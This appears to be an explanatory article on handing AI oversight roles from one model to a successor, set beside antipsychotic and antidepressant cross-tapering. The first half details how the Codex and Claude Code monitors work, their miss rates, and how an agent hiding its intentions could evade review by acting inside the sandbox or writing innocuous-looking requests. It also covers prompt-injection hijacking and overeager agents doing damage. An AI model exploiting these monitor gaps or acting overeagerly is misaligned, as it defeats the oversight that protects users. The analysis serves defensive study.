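# Phased Handover of Oversight from One AI System to Its Successor, on the Model of Cross-Tapering

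## What is handed over when one AI overseer replaces another?

An AI overseer is an AI model that reviews, grades, flags or blocks what another AI model does. Companies build overseers largely for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, such as writing software, running commands, fetching web pages and deleting files. Until recently, a person approved the risky steps. Agents now take more steps than anyone can read carefully, and during 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, both released products in which a second model does most of the approving. Developers bring out new models every few months and retire old ones. Each time the model behind an overseer changes, oversight passes from one AI system to another.

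When doctors change a patient's medication, they can cross-taper, phasing the old drug out while they phase the new one in. Could an oversight role pass from an older model to a newer one in the same way, with both working for a time? That depends first on what the role consists of and how it is handed over now.

A judge is an overseer that gives scores or preferences, usually against a written rubric. It might read two answers to one question and pick the better one. A monitor is an overseer that watches an agent's actions or written reasoning and flags or blocks what looks harmful. The two roles can overlap. OpenAI, for example, trained a code reviewer as part of its coding models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max, and runs automatic review on every code change its engineers propose. OpenAI calls the reviewer an output monitor because it checks the code an agent has produced, though much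 of its work looks like grading.

An overseer's verdict is binding if it decides what happens, and advisory if someone only records it or takes it into account. An overseer can err by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by flagging or blocking a harmless one (a false alarm). A careful handover tries to protect coverage, which is the share of harmful actions that the overseer in force would catch at a given moment.

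Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would object to some of this vocabulary. They use "control" for operational measures that act before or during an event, and "oversight" for governance or review after the fact. By their definition, a monitor that blocks a command before it runs exercises control. AI companies tend to call both "oversight", and an overseer in the sense above may do either. The distinction still matters for a handover, because someone can go back through the logs after a week without review, but it is too late to prevent any harm the agents did during a week without blocking.

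### Two overseers at work

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted zone of the user's computer where it may read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. It used to need the user's permission for anything beyond that zone, often a mundane network request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that these permission prompts made users less safe, because some switched the sandbox off and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had written exceptions that let through every command beginning with "python".

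In Auto-review, a separate agent reviews Codex's requests to run something outside the sandbox, weighing the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, lists what the reviewer receives: a compact transcript with the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, the relevant commands and their results, and the exact action proposed. The reviewer does not receive Codex's hidden reasoning. It can look things up with read-only checks, though it rarely does. It then approves or denies the request and gives a rationale. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end Codex's turn.

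Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped for the user.

The reviewer at that time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. OpenAI measured its recall, the share of harmful cases it caught among those put before it, mostly on artificial cases because real traffic contains few disasters. Recall was 90.3% on cases of overeagerness, where an agent does something damaging in an honest attempt to finish its task. On prompt injection, where text planted in a file or web page hijacks the agent, recall was 99.3% for code-execution and data-theft attacks, and 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering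 were included. However, the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the injection cases it let through were not serious. Recall was 96.1% on MonitoringBench [Hard], which counts a sequence of actions as caught if the reviewer would reject any one of them.

Coverage is recall multiplied by the share of harmful actions that reach the overseer. OpenAI gives no figure for that share, so we can't calculate coverage from these numbers. Suppose one in ten harmful actions took place inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. A reviewer with 90.3% recall would then cover about 81% of all harmful actions, and even a perfect replacement would cover only 90% unless the boundary moved. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless.

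Anthropic's counterpart is auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three filters for the agent's actions. The first lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. The second lets through edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. The third is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each remaining action.

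The classifier receives less information than OpenAI's reviewer does. It gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose and the results its commands return. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile text in a web page never reaches the classifier. Adding the prose and the results made the classifier perform worse on Anthropic's overeagerness test. Giving it only the commands produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

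Each check has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token (the smallest unit of text a model produces), under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. If it is "block", the same model looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data thefts |
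|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but causes more misses. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of only 52 actions, so it could easily be several points off. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asked to "clean up the PR" had not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

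Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced the change a week earlier, citing among other evidence a study in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Later versions made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Overseers of this kind are now in common use, so replacing the model behind one can affect a great many people at once.

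### The parts of an oversight role

OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The phrase refers to a model replacing a person, but it applies equally well to one model replacing another. The sandbox stays the same, as does the written policy, which companies can edit in both products. Only the model that reads and applies the policy changes. That model's role has several parts, though, and an operator could move them to a successor one at a time.

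The first thing handed over is the set of cases that reach the overseer. In Codex these are the requests to leave the sandbox, and in Claude Code they are the cases left after two earlier filters. An operator could give a new overseer all of these, a random tenth, or only the network requests. The handover also includes the material that comes with each case, because a successor that received the agent's prose as well would be doing a different job from its predecessor, even if it judged the same actions.

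Whether an overseer's verdict is binding or advisory is a separate setting, and Claude Code's auto mode uses both options with the same classifier. When the main agent delegates work to a subordinate agent, the classifier can block the delegation. When the results come back, the classifier reviews everything the subordinate did, but it can only attach a warning, and the main agent still receives the results.

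An overseer also alerts people. In the two products, a denial goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent then tries something else or asks the user. A single denial therefore reaches a person only if the agent asks. Auto mode calls in a person after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running as a background job with no person present, Claude Code ends the process instead. A handover plan has to specify where these alerts go while both overseers are running, and whose denials count towards the limits. If each overseer kept a separate count, an agent that never asked the user could be denied nearly twice as many times before the software called anyone in.

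Developers also commonly use judges to score a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. Neither Trębacz and colleagues nor Anthropic describe using their reviewers' verdicts this way, but grading for training has more far-reaching effects than any other part of the role. A wrong binding verdict affects one action, while a habitual grading error shapes the model trained on those grades and remains in it after the judge is gone. An operator can revoke a new overseer's power to block in a minute, but undoing what its grades have taught another model may require retraining that model. That seems a good reason to hand over grading last.

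### Why overseers get replaced

The most obvious reason to replace an overseer is that its underlying model is being withdrawn. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes, that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for everyone who signs in through ChatGPT. Programmers could still use it through OpenAI's API, the interface by which other software calls a model. OpenAI had named GPT-5.4 as its reviewer three months earlier. The notice included instructions to replace it with GPT-5.6 Terra in settings and custom agents, but did not mention Auto-review.

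An overseer can also lose coverage without changing, when the agents it oversees become more capable. Recall figures describe how well an overseer catches the mistakes and attacks in a particular test, and a more capable agent will make subtler mistakes, over longer stretches of work, than the agents whose errors went into that test.

Sometimes a better reviewer becomes available. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted, which gives an operator a reason to upgrade whenever a new model comes out. A reviewer can also improve without a new model. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode for two weeks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, chiefly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. On a fresh set of attacks, the revised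 classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The change was clearly an improvement, but an operator who looked only at the overall miss rate would not have noticed the new misses.

### How replacement happens today

*Purpose-Built Agent Models*, by Vaughan, describes a pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code) that OpenAI merged into Codex on 16 April 2026. This very small edit replaced "gpt-5.4", the name of the model the software called for reviews, with "codex-auto-review". Settings on OpenAI's servers now determine which model that name refers to.

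Vaughan takes this to mean that OpenAI had built a specialised, cheaper model for the job, which is probably reading too much into a name. Two weeks later Trębacz and colleagues still gave the reviewer as GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the edit may not have changed the model at the time. It did change who can replace the reviewer, and how visibly, because OpenAI can now put a different model behind the label without altering the software on the user's machine. Vaughan points out that such settings also let a company send a small part of the traffic to a new model, raise the share gradually, and go back at once if quality drops. A phased handover would need nearly the same controls, although the account does not show OpenAI using them for one.

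The classifier that oversees Claude Code has also changed models. It ran on Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described it, and by November 2026 Anthropic's documentation listed Sonnet 5 as the default. Users of recent versions can choose another model, including Sonnet 4.6. If the default is unavailable, Claude Code uses another model to review the work, in most sessions the same model that is doing it.

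Developers who build on somebody else's model have less say over the timing. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved an application off a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had officially retired. Of the 3,933 changes found, 72% came after the shutdown date. Two coders checked a sample of 300 by hand, and correcting for the false matches they found raised the estimate to 82%. The median change came 39 days after the shutdown.

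The length of notice made a large difference. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes came late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. In 94% of cases the model's name was written into the program's source code, as the reviewer's name was in Codex before April, so someone had to edit the program to change it. Few of the developers formally tested the replacement, and only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite.

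The 82% calls for caution because a change after the shutdown date is not always a repair. Among the genuine late migrations, the coders classed only 40% as fixes to something in live use. Kim also searched for words such as "deprecated" and "model_not_found", which probably turn up more emergencies than quiet upgrades. The sample was also of ordinary applications, mostly prompts with a little code around them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic run their own overseers on their own models and will not learn of a retirement from an error message.

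About 8% of the genuine migrations studied involved silent failure, in which the program hid the error and carried on. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything. A monitor that a company has built on a rented model might fail in the same way. If it treated an error as "nothing to report", it would approve every action until someone noticed.

### Three ways to change over

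In a direct switch, the old overseer stops and the new one starts at the same moment, as happens when an operator changes the model name. This takes few resources, and it is always clear which overseer's verdict counts. However, coverage changes abruptly, rising for some kinds of harm and perhaps falling for others, and the operator can learn which only from tests beforehand or incidents afterwards.

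In a switch with a gap, the old overseer stops before the new one is ready. Few people would choose this, but it often happens by default, as Kim's late migrations show. How bad the gap is depends on what the software does when no verdict arrives. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not run an action if the server returns no verdict on it, and if auto mode is unavailable, a session starts with a person approving the steps. A gap then slows the work and tries people's patience. In a system that lets unreviewed actions through, every action taken during the gap runs unreviewed.

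The remaining way is an overlap, and medicine and engineering each have a model for it. Cross-tapering means reducing an old drug step by step while increasing a new one. The patient takes both for a time so that treatment doesn't lapse during the change. Parallel running means operating an old and a new system on the same work at the same time before retiring the old one. The operator can compare the two outputs case by case and still fall back on the old system.

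An overlap between overseers could serve both purposes. Had the two versions of Anthropic's classifier run side by side, with either one able to block, they would have caught the 2% of attacks that the old version caught and the new one missed, though some of those misses may only reflect how a model's answers ordinarily vary when it gets the same question twice. But every action would have needed two reviews, and operators would have had false alarms from both versions. The comparison with drugs is looser for the dose, because an oversight role has no single quantity that an operator could halve as a doctor halves a dose. The operator would have to decide which part to shift gradually: the share of cases, the power to block, the alarms or the grading.

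Neither OpenAI's post on Auto-review nor Anthropic's two posts on auto mode describes a period in which an outgoing and an incoming overseer judged the same actions. The closest thing to a staged changeover, described in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, is a change in where the review takes place. Claude Code used to send its own requests to the classifier, and Anthropic has been moving that check to its servers in stages, starting with interactive sessions on individual and team plans, then enterprise accounts, then the desktop app. Claude Code falls back to sending its own requests when the server does not review a session. The two arrangements have therefore existed side by side for some time, but each action gets only one review, so the rollout yields no pairs of verdicts to compare.

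## How does cross-tapering work, and does the overlap help patients?

Most research on cross-tapering concerns antipsychotics, the drugs used to treat schizophrenia and other psychoses. Patients often switch antipsychotics, either because the current one does too little or because they can't tolerate its side effects. *Commentary on strategies for switching antipsychotics* (Davis and Leucht, 2008) reports that weight gain is the most common reason for stopping the antipsychotic olanzapine. The illness can return if the old drug wears off before the new one works, but overlapping the two may give the patient the side effects of both.

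### The options

The simplest option is a direct switch, in which the new drug starts at once or the next day. *Behavioral and Psychological Symptoms in Dementia (BPSD) and the Use of Antipsychotics* (Calsolaro, Femminella and colleagues, 2021) recommends that doctors plan this only when the old antipsychotic has caused a serious reaction. But the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's guidance for British clinicians, *SNRIs to other antidepressants*, says a direct switch is normally possible between an SNRI and an SSRI, which are two classes of antidepressant. Both classes block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells, so the new drug can take over much of the old one's action.

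A doctor who wants to keep two drugs apart will taper the old one, wait for the body to clear it, and then start the new one. The wait, known as a washout, reduces the risk of interactions but leaves the patient untreated. Researchers sometimes accept this gap in treatment to see what a new drug does by itself. The short-term trials of the antipsychotic cariprazine, for example, began with a seven-day washout, as Rancans, Dombi and Barabássy (2022) report in *Dosing Cariprazine Within and Beyond Clinical Trials*.

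The remaining methods overlap the drugs. If the new drug needs no build-up, the patient can start it at full dose while gradually coming off the old one. In an ordinary cross-taper, the patient never takes both at full dose. In a plateau cross-taper, the doctor raises the new drug to its full dose, keeps the patient on both at full dose for a while, and then starts reducing the old one. Calsolaro and colleagues want this overlap to last until the new drug reaches its peak concentration. For switches to cariprazine, Rancans and colleagues, some of whom work for its manufacturer, cite expert panels that favour about two weeks on both drugs at full dose.

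### A one-week switch, day by day

*Clinical challenges in the dosing and titration of cariprazine* (Miljević, Vuković and Munjiza-Jovanović, 2024) gives a schedule for switching a patient from 15 mg of aripiprazole a day to 3 mg of cariprazine. Both drugs are partial agonists of the dopamine D2 receptor, a protein on nerve cells that responds to the signalling chemical dopamine. They occupy the receptor and activate it weakly, whereas most older antipsychotics block it.

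Miljević and colleagues treat 7.5 mg of aripiprazole as equivalent to 1.5 mg of cariprazine. The last column below uses that ratio to combine the two doses.

| Day | Aripiprazole | Cariprazine | Total, as mg of cariprazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 15 mg | none | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10 mg | 1.5 mg | 3.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 mg | 1.5 mg | 3.0 |
| 7 | none | 3 mg | 3.0 |

The total barely changes, by design. Miljević and colleagues try to change dopamine receptor occupancy, the share of receptors with drug molecules bound to them, as little as possible. The brief rise on day 1 is partly because cariprazine comes in capsules that patients can't divide. The smallest holds 1.5 mg, so the new dose has to go up in jumps.

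The schedule is less exact than it looks in the table. Equivalent doses depend heavily on the method of calculation. A method based on how symptoms respond to each dose equates 1.5 mg of cariprazine with only 2.25 mg of aripiprazole, which would make this patient's 15 mg of aripiprazole equivalent to 10 mg of cariprazine, well above the approved maximum of 6 mg. The table also lists the doses the patient takes rather than the amounts that reach the brain. Cariprazine and its active breakdown products take about three weeks to reach a stable level, and aripiprazole takes weeks to leave the body. Miljević and colleagues described their schedules as theoretical models and knew of no study that had specifically tested how patients fare after switching to cariprazine.

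Although the two drugs are so similar, the patient takes both for a time instead of switching overnight, mainly because cariprazine, the new drug, has to start at a low dose. Miljević and colleagues explain that a quick start on a higher dose raises the risk of akathisia, a distressing restlessness that leads some patients to give up treatment.

The schedule is longer for drugs that differ more from cariprazine. A patient on 4 mg of risperidone, which blocks D2 receptors outright, switches over two weeks, taking 3 mg of risperidone with 1.5 mg of cariprazine, then 2 mg of risperidone with 3 mg of cariprazine, then cariprazine alone. Olanzapine takes three weeks and clozapine four. These two also block receptors for histamine and acetylcholine, which cariprazine hardly affects, so no dose of cariprazine can replace that part of their action. The overlap can maintain only the effects that both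 drugs share. The slow taper gives the body time to adjust to losing the others.

### Why the last small reductions matter most

Occupancy does not rise in proportion to dose. A simple formula describes the relationship:

occupancy = dose / (dose + half-saturation dose)

The half-saturation dose is the dose at which the drug occupies half of its targets. For the SSRI paroxetine it is about 5 mg, according to a figure in Sørensen, Ruhé and Munkholm (2021), in *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants*. Suppose a patient on 20 mg comes off the drug in four equal steps:

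| Daily dose | Occupancy | Drop from the previous dose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 80% | |
| 15 mg | 75% | 5 points |
| 10 mg | 67% | 8 points |
| 5 mg | 50% | 17 points |
| 0 mg | 0% | 50 points |

Cutting the last 5 mg lowers occupancy ten times as much as cutting the first 5 mg. To lower occupancy by 20 percentage points at a time, the patient would have to go from 20 mg to 7.5, then 3.3, then 1.25, and then stop. Doctors call this hyperbolic tapering, after the shape of the curve relating dose to occupancy. *Outcomes of hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants* notes that pharmaceutical companies don't supply the very low doses needed at the end of such a taper.

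A cruder way to get shrinking steps is to cut a fixed share of the latest dose instead of the original dose. *A Scoping Review of Methods, Guidelines, and Protocols Used for Dose Reduction* gives the example of 25% cuts from 4 mg of risperidone. Cutting by 25% of the original dose each time gives 3, 2 and 1 mg, then zero. Cutting by 25% of the latest dose gives 3, 2.25, 1.69, 1.27, 0.95 mg and so on. These doses never reach zero, so someone has to decide when to stop the drug.

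The evidence for this curve comes from brain scans, though a similar curve may apply to an overseer that reviews a shrinking share of cases. Sørensen and colleagues gathered 17 imaging studies of ten antidepressants, with 294 participants. For citalopram, another SSRI, average occupancy (the share of the drug's target that it reaches) in one brain region was 16% at 1 mg, 42% at 2.5 mg, 67% at 5 mg, 76% at 10 mg and 87% at 60 mg. Each average came from only two or three people. Across the drugs, occupancy levelled off at roughly 80%, so Sørensen and colleagues fitted a curve that multiplies the simple formula by a maximum below 100%. They also note that nobody has shown a relation between occupancy and improvement in depression.

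When two drugs compete for the same receptor, their combined occupancy is *s* / (*s* + 1), where *s* is the sum of each dose divided by that drug's half-saturation dose. In the paroxetine example, 20 mg gives an *s* of 4 and an occupancy of 80%. Halving the dose lowers *s* by 2, and a new drug that adds 2 brings occupancy back to 80%. A well-matched cross-taper could therefore proceed in even steps, without a long series of tiny doses at the end. This holds only if the new drug acts on the same receptor and reaches it in time to replace the old one.

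*PET technology for drug development in psychiatry* cites studies which found that antipsychotics start to work when they block around 65% of D2 receptors, and that the risk of movement problems such as stiffness and tremor is high above roughly 80%. Two drugs that each block 70% of these receptors at full dose would together block about 82%, just above the threshold for side effects. If the doctor instead halved the old drug before the new one had any effect, occupancy would fall to about 54%, well below the level that controls symptoms. The argument for the plateau cross-taper is that some extra side effects for a few weeks are better than a lapse in treatment.

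### Rebound, withdrawal and relapse

When a drug blocks a receptor for months, the body compensates, for instance by making more receptors. If the drug then disappears quickly, the body's own signalling chemical acts on an oversensitive system, and the patient gets roughly the opposite of the drug's effect, which is called rebound. Calsolaro and colleagues list the effects by receptor type. Dopamine rebound can cause psychosis, agitation and involuntary movements. Olanzapine, clozapine and quetiapine make people sleepy and calm by blocking histamine receptors, so stopping them abruptly can cause anxiety and insomnia. Rebound at acetylcholine receptors can cause nausea, sweating, diarrhoea and confusion.

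The risk depends on half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of a drug. It is greatest when a doctor abruptly replaces a drug that clears quickly with one that clears slowly, because a slow-clearing drug also takes longer to build up. A long half-life in the old drug lowers the risk. Cariprazine's main breakdown product has a half-life of one to three weeks, so blood levels fall gradually after the last capsule, and Rancans and colleagues recommend stopping it without a taper while building up the dose of its successor. Fluoxetine, an SSRI, also clears slowly, and the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a guideline on treating depression, exempts it from tapering.

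A patient who becomes agitated and sleepless in the third week of a cross-taper could have rebound from the old drug, akathisia from the new one, or a relapse of the illness. Rebound might justify going back a step, akathisia might justify lowering the dose of the new drug, and a relapse might justify raising it. Because both doses are changing at once, the timing and symptoms may not be enough to identify the cause.

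*Post‐hoc analysis investigating the safety and efficacy of brexpiprazole in Japanese patients* (Ishigooka, Usami and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it can be to judge why a patient gets worse during a switch. It covers 200 patients who switched to brexpiprazole, a newer partial agonist, over four weeks. They added the new drug to the old one for two weeks, then tapered the old one over the next two. Two patients who had been taking olanzapine had a severe worsening of schizophrenia as the taper ended, one on day 28 and one on day 29. The investigators attributed one case to brexpiprazole and judged the other unrelated to it.

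Over eight weeks, 4.9% of patients who switched from aripiprazole left the study, compared with 25.4% of those who switched from other drugs. This fits the idea that switching between similar drugs is easier. But the study did not randomize patients' previous drugs, and those on aripiprazole had milder symptoms at the start. Most of the study's authors work for Otsuka, which makes both drugs.

Comparing patients who switch drugs with patients who stay on their old one makes it easier to see the effect of the switch itself. Correll's 2025 review, *Strategies for Switching Between Oral Dopamine Receptor Antagonist and Partial Agonist Antipsychotics*, includes a trial of 213 patients in which 48% of those who cross-tapered to aripiprazole left within 24 weeks, compared with 27% of those who made no change. Symptoms changed about equally in the two groups. The switchers' cholesterol improved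 more, which was presumably the purpose of the switch, but many of them left even though the drugs had overlapped.

### When overlap is dangerous

Some pairs of drugs are dangerous together at any dose. The best-known danger is serotonin syndrome, in which too much serotonin activity causes agitation, tremor, sweating and fever, and in severe cases death. Monoamine oxidase inhibitors (MAOIs), an older class of antidepressant, stop the body from breaking serotonin down, while SSRIs and SNRIs stop nerve cells from taking it back up. Doctors must not combine an MAOI with an SSRI or SNRI, so they can't cross-taper between them.

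The patient needs a washout instead. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, it should last 7 to 14 days between the SNRI venlafaxine and an MAOI, and 5 to 14 days after duloxetine; a specialist chooses the exact length. A patient moving from an SNRI to moclobemide, a milder MAOI, should wait seven days. A patient moving to clomipramine, a drug from another class that also strongly blocks serotonin reuptake, tapers and stops the SNRI, then starts clomipramine at a low dose the next day. The service also warns that fluoxetine can still interact with other medicines five or six weeks after the last dose, so a patient who stopped taking it a month ago may be in an overlap without knowing it.

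One drug can also raise the level of another by slowing its removal from the body. Fluvoxamine, an SSRI, does this to the antidepressant agomelatine, and the NHS service advises a four-day gap between them. In such a pair, the prescribed dose of the new drug is a poor guide to how much of it is in the patient's body.

With antipsychotics, the usual problem is that side effects add up. Freudenreich (2026), in *Switching Oral Antipsychotics*, lists sedation, low blood pressure on standing, movement problems, and a change in heart rhythm called QT prolongation. Freudenreich, a psychiatrist at Harvard, generally prefers the plateau method but would start reducing the old drug earlier if both drugs cause one of these effects. Davis and Leucht make the same exception.

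Overlap can also be harmless but give little protection. The NHS service expects no interaction between an SNRI and agomelatine, but it also doesn't expect agomelatine to prevent SNRI withdrawal symptoms, because the two drugs work differently. The patient takes both antidepressants for several weeks and may still have withdrawal symptoms.

### What the trials found

*Assessment of strategies for switching patients from olanzapine to risperidone* (Ganguli, Brar and colleagues, 2008) is the trial that best separates the two kinds of overlap. It enrolled 123 outpatients in the United States with schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder. All of them started risperidone on the same schedule, reaching 4 mg a day on the fourth day, but they were randomly assigned to one of three ways of stopping olanzapine. One group stopped at once, another took half the usual dose for a week before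 stopping, and the third took the full dose for a week and half for another week, which amounts to a short plateau cross-taper.

Over six weeks, 25% of the patients who stopped abruptly left the study, compared with 28% of those who went straight to half a dose and 12% of those on the plateau schedule. Symptom scores improved overall and did not differ significantly between the groups. Psychosis worsened in 13% of the patients who stopped abruptly, none of those who went straight to half a dose and 5% of those on the plateau schedule.

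The dropout result is suggestive but fragile. The three groups lost 10, 11 and 5 patients. The reported relative risk of 0.83 (p = 0.039) matches the ratio of completion rates, not dropout rates. A standard chi-squared test on the same counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, so different outcomes for two or three patients could have changed the conclusion. A week on half the dose also did no better than stopping abruptly, which is odd if more overlap is always better. Ganguli and colleagues call the advantage of the plateau schedule "of uncertain significance". Janssen, the maker of risperidone, paid for the trial. This is more reason to doubt the claim that patients did well on risperidone than the comparison between schedules, since every group ended up on the same drug.

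Reviewers who pooled trials have reached two different answers, depending on what they compared. *Immediate vs Gradual Discontinuation in Antipsychotic Switching* (Takeuchi, Kantor and colleagues, 2017) combined nine randomised trials with 1,416 patients. It found no significant difference in dropout, symptoms or side effects between stopping the old drug at once and tapering it, although some differences appeared in switches to olanzapine or ziprasidone.

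*Immediate versus wait-and-gradual discontinuation in antipsychotic switching* (Takeuchi and Remington, 2020) covers only tapers that began after a delay, so that patients took the full dose of the old drug while starting the new one. Four trials with 351 patients had usable data. Patients who stopped the old drug at once were 1.58 times as likely to leave the study as those who tapered after a delay (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.17). No other outcome differed significantly. Ganguli's trial has the design this analysis covers, so the two results may come partly from the same patients.

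The evidence doesn't show that all the benefit comes from waiting and none from tapering. Takeuchi and Remington mention an earlier analysis that compared the two kinds of taper directly and found no significant difference. The trials were also short. Smith (2021), in *How to Switch Antipsychotics*, reports that most of the delayed tapers took one week and that follow-up averaged five to six weeks. If a patient keeps taking the old drug for the first two weeks of a six-week trial, problems from stopping it have only four weeks to appear.

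Dropout is also an imprecise measure. It includes people who move away or change their minds, and patients who know their old drug was stopped all at once may be quicker to leave. Still, patients who drop out of a trial often stop taking the new drug too, which in ordinary treatment would be a failed switch.

Correll's review covers studies published between 2010 and 2024. Of those that reported how patients switched, about 70% used a cross-taper, but only four trials, with 666 patients between them, statistically compared one method with another. Their dropout rates point in different directions:

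| New drug | Patients | Dropout, faster withdrawal of the old drug | Dropout, slower withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aripiprazole | 79 | 24% (over 1 week) | 44% (over 4 weeks) |
| Clozapine | 33 | 0% (at once) | 17% (over 3 weeks) |
| Iloperidone, first 2 weeks | 500 | 10.0% (at once) | 8.7% (over 2 weeks) |
| Ziprasidone | 54 | 33% (at once) | 28% (fast taper), 17% (slow taper) |

The iloperidone trial, by far the largest, found almost no difference in overall dropout. However, 10.8% of the patients who switched abruptly dropped out because of adverse events in the first two weeks, compared with 5.4% of those who cross-tapered. By week 12 the gap had narrowed, with 15.0% and 10.4% having dropped out for this reason. In this trial, the overlap seems to have made the switch easier to tolerate without making the new drug work better. Few studies in the review reported how often patients took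 sedatives during the switch, and sedatives could have hidden withdrawal symptoms in any of the groups.

There is even less evidence for antidepressants. eTG complete's prescribing guide, *Switching antidepressants*, notes that there is little evidence on which method is best. The NHS service allows two to four weeks for most cross-tapers between antidepressants, with the speed depending on how well the patient tolerates it. Some trials have switched people between antidepressants, but only in order to test something else. *Clinical Switching Strategies of Various Antidepressants to Vortioxetine in the PREDDICT Trial* (Mills, Sampson and colleagues, 2020), for instance, describes how participants changed to vortioxetine so that the researchers could study the effect of adding an anti-inflammatory drug. Such a study can show that a schedule is feasible, but not that it works better than a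 direct switch.

### Does the speed matter, or the level?

Researchers disagree about why patients relapse when they come off antipsychotics, and the answer affects what an overlap has to achieve. If patients relapse because receptor occupancy falls below a certain level, a cross-taper has to keep the combined effect of the two drugs above that level but can otherwise be quick. If the cause is a rapid fall, patients might need a slow taper even when the combined effect stays high enough, especially if the old drug acts on receptors that the new one doesn't.

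*Helping people to discontinue antipsychotics*, from December 2025, favours slow tapering and compares relapse to altitude sickness, which depends more on how fast a climber ascends than on how high. McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues argue the opposite in *Absolute Receptor Occupancy, Not Rate of Decline, Predicts Relapse* (2026), a reply to Mark Horowitz, a leading advocate of hyperbolic tapering. Two of those colleagues, Jauhar and Taylor, co-wrote the 2021 paper in which Horowitz proposed the method for antipsychotics.

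Much of the dispute is about long-acting injections, which leave the body over weeks or months and so taper themselves. People who stop injections relapse less often than people who stop tablets, and *Are Depot Antipsychotics Ever Self-Tapering?*, from September 2026, suggests slow clearance is the likely reason. McCutcheon and colleagues reply that in the trials of one such drug, paliperidone, patients who *stayed* on injections also relapsed less often than those who stayed on tablets. Compared with continued treatment in the same trial, stopping injections was about as harmful as stopping tablets. This is a good objection because comparing patients within the same trial removes differences between trials that have nothing to do with how fast the drug leaves the body.

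They also cite a meta-analysis in which stopping abruptly multiplied the risk of relapse by 2.32 and stopping gradually multiplied it by 3.27, but the difference was not statistically significant. They cite a 2025 trial by Gangadin and colleagues that found no link between relapse and tapering speed. They argue that slower tapers sometimes look safer because patients spend more of the study on an effective dose.

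Their own test of speed is less decisive because it relies on injections, with which occupancy never falls very fast, so it could miss harm from a truly abrupt stop. *Correlations between receptor occupancy change and mental state*, a small pilot study from 2025, found signs that faster changes in occupancy came before symptoms worsened, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. McCutcheon and colleagues don't recommend abrupt stopping either. With a gradual reduction, the doctor sees the patient more often and can restore the dose quickly if symptoms return.

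All of this research is about stopping treatment, whereas a patient who switches has a new drug to rely on. The level explanation has more support from trials. If it's right, the most important part of a cross-taper is making sure the new drug works before the old one is stopped, and extending the end of the taper helps less.

### Cross-tapers that stall

Someone has to complete every overlap by stopping the old drug. Takeuchi and colleagues concluded that immediate discontinuation might be the better choice, partly because it is simple and a stalled cross-taper can leave the patient on two antipsychotics indefinitely. This can happen when the patient feels better halfway through, nobody knows whether to credit the new drug or the combination, and the next reduction looks like an unnecessary risk. In one small study in Correll's review, doctors used a plateau cross-taper to aripiprazole at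 a pace they chose. After two years, only three of the 11 patients had switched to aripiprazole alone.

Freudenreich has seen enough of what he calls "stalled tapers" to set a time limit. Most switches should take one or two months, and three at most. He tells patients from the start that the aim is to end up on one drug, keeps the schedule simple enough to follow, and sees them regularly, perhaps weekly, until the switch is over.

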